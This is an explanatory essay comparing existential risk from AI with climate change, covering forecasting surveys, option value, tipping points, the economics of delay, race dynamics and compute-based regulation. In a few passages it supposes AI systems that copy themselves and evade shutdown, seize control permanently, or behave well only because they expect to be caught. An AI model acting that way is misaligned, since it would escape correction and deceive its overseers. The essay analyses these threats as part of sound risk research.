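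Waiting until 2100 would hardly help either. Suppose an observer considers the experts' and superforecasters' figures for AI equally likely to be right. Humanity's survival to 2100 has a 97% chance under the experts' figure and a 99.62% chance under the superforecasters', so seeing it happen should raise the observer's confidence in the superforecasters' figure only from 50% to 50.7%. Forecasters can show skill on rare events only by forecasting a great many of them, which isn't possible for human extinction.

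### Why argument did not close the gap

Four months of paid debate changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how worried other people were.

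Karger then helped bring together 22 people with opposite views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, the two groups largely came to understand one another's arguments. But the answer to the best question they could find that would be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

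Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of disaster were also close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, when the organizers extended the horizon to 1,000 years and widened the outcome to include a collapse in population and well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Many of the sceptics think the danger will come later, so a forecast that stops in 2100 can make them appear to believe AI is safe.

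The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. They gave such a finding only a 1% chance by 2030.

### Newer forecasts

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants expected much slower progress than has occurred. In a survey at the end, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a median date of 2047. The newer definition of AGI leaves out physical work, but the shift is so large that this probably does not explain all of it. In 2022 the superforecasters also said that AGI by 2070 would more than quadruple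 the risk of extinction from AI, so by their own reasoning their 0.38% estimate of that risk now looks too low.

Even the newer forecast dates may be too late. The median expert on that panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2030. During the survey, one model reached three hours and six minutes. Chan and colleagues report that the length of such tasks doubles every three months for the best systems. If that pace continues, AI would reach eight hours about four months after that model's result.

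The institute's next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The respondents were members of the public and the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert estimate for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant that AI would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. In that case, the median expert estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

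The panel did not give a separate figure for climate change, but its answers limit how large that figure could be. With rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI, leaving 33% for everything else. If the causes don't overlap, this makes AI at least twice as large a risk as climate change. With slow progress, AI's share falls to about 30%. Climate change could then be the larger risk, but only if it made up more than three sevenths of the remainder, which also includes nuclear war and pandemics. Some panel members disagreed that the causes can be separated, because they expect AI to play a part in almost any catastrophe.

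Combining these forecasts into a single figure requires a probability for each speed of progress. An earlier LEAP survey asked people to predict which scenario their fellow panel members would say best matched the state of AI in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert expected 23% of fellow members to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's report first presented that figure as the scenario's probability. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded the report after a critic pointed this out.

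Other recent surveys cover AI alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each of 18 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

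### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who work on existential risk have usually concluded that it is large, so a high figure from such a summit is unsurprising. Similar selection affected the 2022 tournament. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Selection can also lower estimates, and Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. However, three superforecasters told him they had stayed away because they thought the risks were not worth forecasting.

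In the tournament, however, specialists agreed with the superforecasters about the risk of natural extinction, for which the Earth's history provides past events to count. They gave probabilities seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction from nuclear war and AI, for which there is no such record. Specialists may see dangers that others miss, or they may have convinced themselves that the risks are higher than they are. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

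Forecasts can vary as much with the definition of catastrophe as with the group surveyed. The 272 experts counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. A single cyberattack might cause $100 billion in losses without killing anybody. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress.

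Requiring the deaths to occur within five years also makes climate change look less dangerous relative to AI. An AI-designed pandemic that killed 800 million people in one year would count, but warming that killed the same number evenly over 50 years would not, because only 1% of humanity would die in any five-year period.

Estimates for the same event can also depend on how the question is worded. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the tournament's organizers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff expects this to affect experts and superforecasters less, but how much it affects them is unknown. AI researchers' estimates can be inconsistent too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The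 median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, although that is only one way the first outcome could happen.

McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave an average 18% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and a 2016 survey in which the median chance given for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The lower figure doesn't show that researchers became less worried, because a few very high answers can raise an average a lot without changing the median.

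### Levels and ratios

Some of these distortions cancel out when the same people judge two risks in the same way. In the tournament, the experts' figure for extinction from AI is 5.5 times their figure for nuclear war, and the superforecasters' is 5.1 times theirs. The two groups' ratios are close even though their figures for AI differ about eightfold.

The two risk estimates would still support very different budgets. With λ = 100, removing a 0.38% risk justifies giving up as much as 28% of a year's consumption, and removing a 3% risk justifies giving up as much as 75%. Ratios can help rank risks but don't show how much preventing any of them is worth.

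No such clean comparison exists for AI and climate change, so the best available example combines two studies. It keeps Good Judgment's 1% for climate change and changes only the source of the AI figure.

| Source of the AI figure | AI | Climate change | AI divided by climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% | 0.38 |
| Domain experts | 3% | 1% | 3 |

Climate change is more than twice as large a risk as AI in the first row but a third as large in the second, so which risk ranks higher depends on the choice of experts.

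The climate figure is almost certainly too high for this purpose, because it counts any extinction that would not have happened without warming. A nuclear war that began over water would count, even though the weapons would be the direct cause of the deaths. The figure also equals the 1% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction from all causes. A group that held both views would have to believe that every route to extinction, including an AI takeover, depends on climate change.

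If warming were the main cause in only a tenth of those cases, the climate figure would fall to 0.1% and the ratios would rise to 3.8 and 30. AI would then rank first in both rows. Switching from superforecasters to experts multiplies the ratio by about eight, whatever the climate figure.

That eightfold change comes partly from comparing AI specialists with climate generalists. If climate specialists were also eight times as pessimistic as generalists about climate change, using specialists for both risks would restore the original ratio. They might not be that pessimistic, given arguments like Halstead's that even severe warming would leave large regions habitable.

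Metaculus, a forecasting website, has come closer to using one method for both risks. It asked users what would be to blame if a global catastrophe killed at least 10% of humanity. At one point, their answers were 34% for AI and 6% for climate change or attempts to engineer the climate, a ratio of nearly six. The question assumes that a catastrophe happens, which sets aside disagreement over how likely one is. But it has the same five-year limit, which lowers the share for climate change, and the shares for AI, climate change, nuclear war, natural pandemics, nanotechnology and "other" add up to 105% even without engineered pandemics.

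## Irreversibility and the time left to learn

The estimates of both risks are very uncertain. One response is to put off the big decisions until better evidence arrives, which works only if the evidence comes in time and the delay itself does no lasting damage.

### The value of being able to wait

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility changes a cost-benefit analysis. Arrow and Fisher considered a tract of wild land. An owner who builds on it can't get the wilderness back, but one who waits can still build later. Waiting therefore has a value beyond that of the wilderness itself, because the owner can use what they learn in the meantime to decide. This extra value is called option value, though the OECD and many environmental economists call it quasi-option value because the shorter name already referred to an older idea.

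Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact formula. Let B(0, θ) be the future benefit of leaving the land wild and B(1, θ) the future benefit of building on it, where θ stands for facts that nobody knows yet. Then

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The first term is what an owner can expect who learns θ and then picks the better use. The second is for an owner who has to pick now, on the averages. The first is never smaller than the second, and the result does not depend on any dislike of risk.

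An invented example shows how much this can matter. A new technology yields 10 if it is safe and costs 80 if it is dangerous, the chance of danger is 10%, and nobody can withdraw it after the launch. Launching now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1

Waiting costs 2, because the benefits come later. If society is sure to learn the truth during the wait, it launches only a safe technology, and waiting is worth

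0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

Now suppose that the chance of learning the truth is only one in four. Otherwise society knows no more than before and launches anyway, which is worth 1. Waiting is then worth

0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 − 2 = 1

Waiting is then no better than launching at once, and it is worse if the chance of learning is any smaller. Waiting is worthwhile only if we learn something from it. Fisher makes the same point about his own model, in which postponing doesn't benefit an owner who learns nothing.

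People often confuse option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of waiting, which can be. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected the economist A. Myrick Freeman on this point in *Quasi-Option Value*. In the example, option value is 8 times the chance of learning. At a one-in-ten chance it is 0.8, but waiting loses 2, so society ends up 1.2 worse off. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to count the lost option value when deciding whether to act, but it doesn't by itself justify stopping.

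The example also depends on the launch being final. If society could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 8, launching now would be worth 8.2, more than waiting would be worth even if it revealed for certain whether the technology was dangerous. Waiting could also be worthwhile if research during that time made the technology safer. If the wait cut the chance of danger from 10% to 5% without revealing anything else, it would be worth 3.5, and any cut to below about 7.8% would justify waiting.

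### How long warming lasts

In the models that Fortunat Joos and colleagues compared in 2013, about 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide was still in the air after a century, and roughly a quarter after a thousand years. Temperature comes down even more slowly. Once emissions stop, the oceans go on absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but they also take up less and less heat, which warms the surface. The two effects roughly cancel, so the planet stays near its peak temperature for centuries.

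Sea level takes longest to stabilise, because deep water keeps warming and ice sheets keep melting after air temperatures stop rising. Most of the rise caused by this century's emissions will happen after everyone now alive has died. The IPCC's 2021 report projected a rise of 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, 2 to 6 metres at 2°C, and 19 to 22 metres at 5°C.

### Tipping points

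Greenland shows how a tipping point works. As its ice sheet melts, the surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Past some temperature, the melting continues even without further warming. Later cooling to just below that temperature would not restore the ice, because the bare ground would be much lower than the old ice surface.

The table gives thresholds in degrees above preindustrial temperature. The estimates come from David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), except the coral threshold, which comes from the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by an international team led from the University of Exeter.

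| Part of the climate system | Threshold (range) | Time the change takes (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5) | about 10 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) |

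Warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, which is already past the central estimate of the threshold for coral. The 2025 report also lowered the bottom of the threshold range for the Amazon, where deforestation adds to the drying, to 1.5°C. UNEP found in 2026 that warming will peak at 1.7–1.8°C even on the lowest remaining pathway, which would take the world past the central estimates for both ice sheets.

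The Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water towards Europe, is the most disputed case. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) simulated extreme warming and floods of meltwater in 34 climate models. The circulation weakened but survived in all of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water up. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) looked at the few models that run past 2100 and found that the circulation shut down in the following century in 70% of runs with high emissions and 25% of runs with low emissions. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a circulation that has only weakened by 2100 could still shut down by 2200.

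Slow systems such as ice sheets can survive a short overshoot of their tipping thresholds, but a long overshoot is dangerous even if temperatures later fall. Nils Bochow and colleagues found in 2023 that a simulated Greenland ice sheet could survive a period above its threshold if warming fell back to about 1.5°C within a few centuries. Tessa Möller and colleagues estimated in 2024 that current policies would bring a 45% chance of tipping at least one of four systems (the two ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon) by 2300, even if people later brought warming back below 1.5°C.

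None of these changes would end humanity by itself. Losing the Amazon forest might add 0.1 to 0.2°C, and a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation would be a disaster for European farming. They matter here because each one reduces the range of climates that later generations can choose from.

### Undoing it afterwards

Removing carbon dioxide from the air comes closest to reversing climate change. At $100 a tonne, well below today's price for removal by machine, the 320 billion tonnes of removal in UNEP's most ambitious pathway would cost $32 trillion. At the 10,000 tonnes that machines removed in 2024, it would take 32 million years. New and restored forests remove far more, around 2 billion tonnes a year, but a fire can release the carbon again within hours. Removal also lowers the temperature without refreezing an ice sheet or restoring a dead reef.

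Reflecting sunlight would work faster. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the planet by about half a degree for more than a year. Aircraft could spread similar particles for perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, which is very little compared with the damage from warming. But the carbon dioxide would remain and keep acidifying the oceans, and the particles fall out within a year or two. If a war or a depression stopped the flights after decades of rising emissions, much of the warming they had prevented would arrive within ten or twenty years.

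Such a scheme therefore replaces one commitment with another. If the chance of a long interruption were 1% each year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 37%, and the carbon dioxide would outlast the century. Reflecting sunlight makes sense as a way to lower a temporary peak in warming while people cut emissions and remove carbon. If it were used to put off those cuts, every government for generations would have to keep the planes flying.

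### Money that nobody can get back

Climate policy also involves irreversible choices, which Weitzman described as the first of two dilemmas. Accumulated greenhouse gases may prove ruinously expensive, but a huge investment in clean energy may prove partly unnecessary, and the money spent on a wind farm cannot be recovered. The OECD makes the same point about fishing fleets, because a boat built for one purpose is worth little if that purpose disappears.

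Option value is therefore a reason to emit less and also a reason to spend less on avoiding emissions. The first reason is stronger, because the effects of emitting too much last much longer than those of spending too much. A solar farm wears out after about thirty years, and even an unneeded one produces electricity, whereas the carbon dioxide from a coal plant keeps warming the planet for centuries after the plant closes. This favours cutting emissions early, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. A crash programme that cost a tenth of world output would be a serious loss even if it lasted only one generation.

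Weitzman's second dilemma is about learning. The climate takes centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases, so by the time the evidence is clear, much of the warming is already on its way. Climate disasters therefore leave less time to change course than their slow development suggests.

Climate science has also been slow to narrow its estimates. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013 and narrowed it only in 2021, to 2.5 to 4°C. Over those 42 years carbon dioxide rose from about 337 to 416 parts per million. Waiting from 1979 for a better estimate before acting would have meant waiting through most of the warming so far.

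### Whether AI allows a second attempt

The fear with AI is that the first serious failure would be permanent, because a superintelligence that had taken control could prevent people from taking it back. The loss in the example would then be the full 80, because people could not withdraw the technology at 8. People made aircraft and medicines safe through trial and error, but they would have no chance to try again after this kind of failure.

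The opposing argument is that AI improves gradually rather than jumping from harmless systems to an all-powerful one. Companies release a somewhat more capable model every few months, and faults show up while people can still fix them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this view rather well. It did real harm, but people could still switch the models off, and it changed minds. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown partly because of the attack and partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

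Gradual release helps only if small failures resemble large ones. A model too weak to take control will either not try or fail, and neither outcome reveals much about a model that could succeed. A capable system that behaved well only because it expected to be caught would look like a safe one. Gradual release does let people correct most of AI's faults, but it is hard to test safely whether this also works for attempts to take control.

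### A case for adopting slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents the best-known economic model of the question. In the model, each of many sectors in an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology grows faster, but it may also lead to a disaster, such as mass disinformation or cyberattacks that halt production. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

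Society starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming and updates it as time passes. If a is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, then as long as nothing happens

dμ/dt = −a × μ × (1 − μ)

Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. A sector should switch once this year's gain from switching exceeds the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the loss if it cannot.

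Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance of disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If it struck, half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it and would suffer damages of one to five times their output. The chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the last sectors should switch to it after about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, they should wait almost 60.

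Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The faster growth it brings makes the eventual disaster worse. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little compared with the chance of spoiling that future.

The wait is long partly because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old, so delaying adoption loses almost nothing at first. In the slower case, where the advantage grows by about half a per cent a year, the formula has the first sector switch after about 18 years, when the new technology is only 11% better. AI's advantage has grown faster than that since 2023. The model also concerns adoption by ordinary businesses, whereas a loss of control could begin inside an AI company before any customer had used the system.

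The most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose it mainly for simplicity, and say that early adoption might in practice increase the risk or speed up learning.

### Learning by building

Fisher and Hanemann had already considered cases where that assumption fails. An oil company finds out whether there is oil off California by drilling, whereas a biologist can study the medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down. When information comes only from development, they wrote, the case for some development is stronger, and the decision then depends on how much development is needed to get the information.

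Return to the example and suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals the truth. If the technology is dangerous, the trial costs 8. With the same delay cost of 2, the trial is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 − 2 = 6.2

which is far better than a full launch and nearly as good as free knowledge. But if the trial could itself cause the full loss of 80, it would be worth −1. The disagreement about AI is largely about which of these trials the next model is.

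In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans favors faster adoption. If regulators discover harms by watching AI in use, faster adoption generally reveals those harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. This argument is persuasive for biased hiring software but much less so for harms that would remove the regulator.

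In 2023, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei now thinks the letter came too early. According to Ball, Amodei compares studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also call the letter premature in hindsight, because the stronger systems built after it had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They published the paper in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so their assessment of harm does not account for that attack.

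The second half of their argument is better than the first. A safe outcome is little evidence of whether the risk was worth taking, because even with a 5% chance of disaster, the world would have come through unharmed 95% of the time. But researchers did learn more from the later models, which counts against any pause so early that there is nothing worth studying.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that a regulator cap how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, and raise or hold the cap as it learns from the technology's use and from the passage of time. Below the cap, the company may do as it likes. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it cares about harm to others. Roughly, a company that chooses to go slower than the cap must have seen a reason to keep its options open, and society gains from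 that caution too, because it loses more from a disaster than the company does. They leave open where the cap should be.

Timing matters as well, because safety knowledge goes out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts this into an equation for the stock of safety knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y − d × (dF/dt) × S

Here F is the capability of the best systems, y is the effort put into safety, σ(F) is the knowledge gained per unit of effort, and d is how fast old knowledge loses its value as systems advance. If half of that knowledge stays useful after each step in capability, only an eighth of today's work is still useful after three steps. This favors pausing late, when stronger models are also better research assistants. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs this against the dangers that a late pause leaves unaddressed in the meantime, and finds that learning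 first is best if σ(F) is constant and knowledge keeps its value. Nobody has measured d. A method for interpreting a model's internal workings might carry over to its successors almost intact, while a list of one model's flaws might be useless within a year.

### Sixty to ninety days

The delays now proposed are much shorter than forty years. In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. It suggests a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.

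Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This suggests the company learned something, though the number of fixes doesn't show how much safer it is.

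The wait's design is more impressive than its length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment not to use the new model during the wait for research on improving "the capabilities of future AI models." The ban doesn't cover safety research, so safety researchers could have the best tool to themselves for two weeks. In terms of the example, the wait would stop the launch while letting the learning continue.

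Häggström is nevertheless scathing. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. At fourteen days each, those generations would take twelve weeks.

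Even that kind of multiplication can mislead, because the company continues its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two".

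Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project itself in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gets similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would gain two or three days. These estimates are medians from wide ranges, in a model whose inputs are partly judgement. It still seems right that the delays would be short, since a rule that holds back only the newest tool can't slow the work much when the second-newest is nearly as good. Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one, along with an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

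Four months is worth having if researchers know what to do with it. If they need ten years, it changes very little.

### Yearly risks and transition risks

McAleese takes the distinction between state risks and step risks from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk grows the longer humanity is exposed to it, as with an asteroid strike, which could happen in any century. A step risk is concentrated around a single change, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and is largely over once that change has gone well.

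The two kinds give opposite advice about delay. Putting off a dangerous transition leaves more time to prepare for it. But a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from asteroids, pandemics and war, so each year without one means another year of exposure. Delay lowers the total as long as

fall in transition risk from a year's preparation > yearly risk that safe AI would remove

McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 0.0001 points a year, so if they were the only other risks, the case for delay would be overwhelming. Human-made risks are much larger. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for everything except AI add up to about 9% over a century,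 or roughly 0.1 points a year. On McAleese's guess, a year of delay would still remove about ten times as much risk as it adds. Delay would increase the total risk if a year of research lowered the risk from AI by only 0.05 points, which is possible if researchers are stuck or their knowledge becomes outdated.

Delaying AI is harder to justify for people who care mainly about those now alive. Around 62 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the population. If safe AI halved that, as in one of Jones's scenarios, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of nearly 0.4% of people now living. A year of preparation would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to offset those deaths. This comparison overstates the harm from delay, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill people with decades left to live.

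Climate change is closer to a yearly risk, though the yearly danger grows as carbon dioxide accumulates, and tipping points add small transitions. Delaying AI postpones the hazard, whereas delaying climate policy postpones the remedy while emissions of about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year add to the hazard, so a person can want to slow down AI and speed up emission cuts for the same reason.

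Suppose, generously, that a safe superintelligence would end carbon dioxide emissions on the day it arrived. Each year's delay in building it would then add at most about 0.02°C of warming, and a ten-year pause about 0.2°C. That is roughly the difference between UNEP's warming projections for current policies and for full delivery of the latest pledges. The extra warming would do real harm, but the harm would be small compared with the benefit of reducing the risk of extinction by even one percentage point.

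### Which comes first

Most forecasts have AI arriving before the worst of the warming. Metaculus users have given a median date of 2033 for an AGI that can also control robots, with a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2045. The superforecasters surveyed in 2026 gave a date of 2047, if AGI arrives this century at all.

At the recent pace of 0.27°C a decade, warming would pass 1.5°C around 2030 and reach about 1.6°C in 2033 and just under 2°C in 2047. By then it would have passed the central estimates of the thresholds for coral and both ice sheets, but would still be well below those for the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation. Nearly all the ice would still be there. Decisions about climate change have to be made long before most of the consequences arrive, whereas with AI the gap might be a few months.

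A risk that comes sooner leaves less time to learn, even though its timing doesn't make it larger. AI safety research that takes ten years to produce results should therefore already have begun. Expecting AGI to come first also tempts people to rely on it to solve climate change. If carbon dioxide emissions stay at today's level until AGI arrives, they will add about 0.14°C of warming if it arrives in 2033 and 0.42°C if it arrives in 2047. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2033 and be both safe and useful might accept the smaller increase. But there is a one-in-four chance that AGI comes after 2045, and no guarantee that it will help, so cutting emissions is an inexpensive way to protect against being wrong about AI.

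## Who causes each risk and who can stop it

A power company that burns coal keeps the income and shares the warming with everybody else. Similarly, an AI company that takes risks keeps the profits if things go well and shares the harm if they don't. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, meaning only that the damage is missing from the accounts of whoever makes the decision, which is true of both risks. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a book on world politics, objects that the term treats environmental damage as outside the economy, but that isn't what economists mean by it.

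For AI, the gap between the harm a company causes and the loss its shareholders bear can be very large. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even at that valuation they would bear less than 0.1% of the loss.

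### A commons and a race

In a hypothetical world of 100 equal states, cutting emissions costs a state 10 and prevents damage worth 30. That benefit is spread evenly over all 100 states, so the state gets back only 0.3, and cutting leaves it 9.7 worse off whatever the others do. If all 100 cut, each pays 10 and gains 30. A group of 34 states would already gain by cutting together, since each would get back 34 × 0.3, or 10.2, but each member would do better still by leaving while the rest stayed.

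A single country that keeps emitting while others cut back does little damage to the climate. One that emits 1% of the world's carbon dioxide, or 400 million tonnes a year, adds about 0.0002°C of warming each year.

Suppose two AI companies compete in a market worth 100. If both pace themselves or both race, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 90 and its rival earns 10. The chance of a catastrophe that hits both is 2% if both pace themselves, 10% if one races and 12% if both race. The second racer adds little risk because one reckless company is enough to cause a catastrophe. The table shows a company's earnings minus its expected loss from a catastrophe. The third column includes only the loss of its business. The fourth also includes the value its managers place on their own lives and everyone else's.

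| The company | Its rival | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 48 | 30 |
| Races | Paces | 80 | −10 |
| Paces | Races | 0 | −90 |
| Races | Races | 38 | −70 |

A company that puts the loss at 100 should race whatever its rival does, just as each state should keep emitting. A company that puts it at 1,000 should do whatever its rival does, whether that is pacing or racing. When both companies put it at 1,000, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each wants to pace as long as the other does, so an agreement would hold without any penalty if each could check that the other was complying.

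The difficulty is that each company has to trust its rivals to hold back. In the example, a worried company should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. With five rivals, each 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is slightly under 33%, just below that threshold. One company that dismisses the danger is enough to make the worried ones race too.

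An agreement on AI needs fewer parties than one on climate change, but nearly all of them have to keep it. The world gets most of the benefit if nine tenths of its emitters cut their emissions to zero, whereas the risk from AI only falls from 12% to 10% if one of the two AI companies holds back.

States face the same problem. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and he wants the United States to seek an arrangement with China. He notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. He opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

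Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for whichever company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In the example, a company that considers only its business would race unless the good reputation it gained by not racing was worth at least 32. Reputation could plausibly make up for the cost of a cheap safety practice, but it is less likely to make up for losing the lead.

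### Tonnes of carbon and units of intelligence

Governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas that people burn, and anyone with the right instrument can check the world total by measuring the air. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, because training a large model takes many chips. Existing laws rely on this measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26.

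In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its leading models had used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, companies keep learning to get more from the same chips, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models.

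Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring the models themselves by their perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone because it also captures gains in efficiency.

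Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), is less convinced, and points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning. In that second stage of training, the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes it capable. The limit would also be easy to game, and would push companies to put more effort into the second stage. A limit on carbon dioxide would have a similar flaw if it led companies to emit methane instead, but climate scientists can convert both gases to one scale, and AI researchers have no such conversion for the two stages of training.

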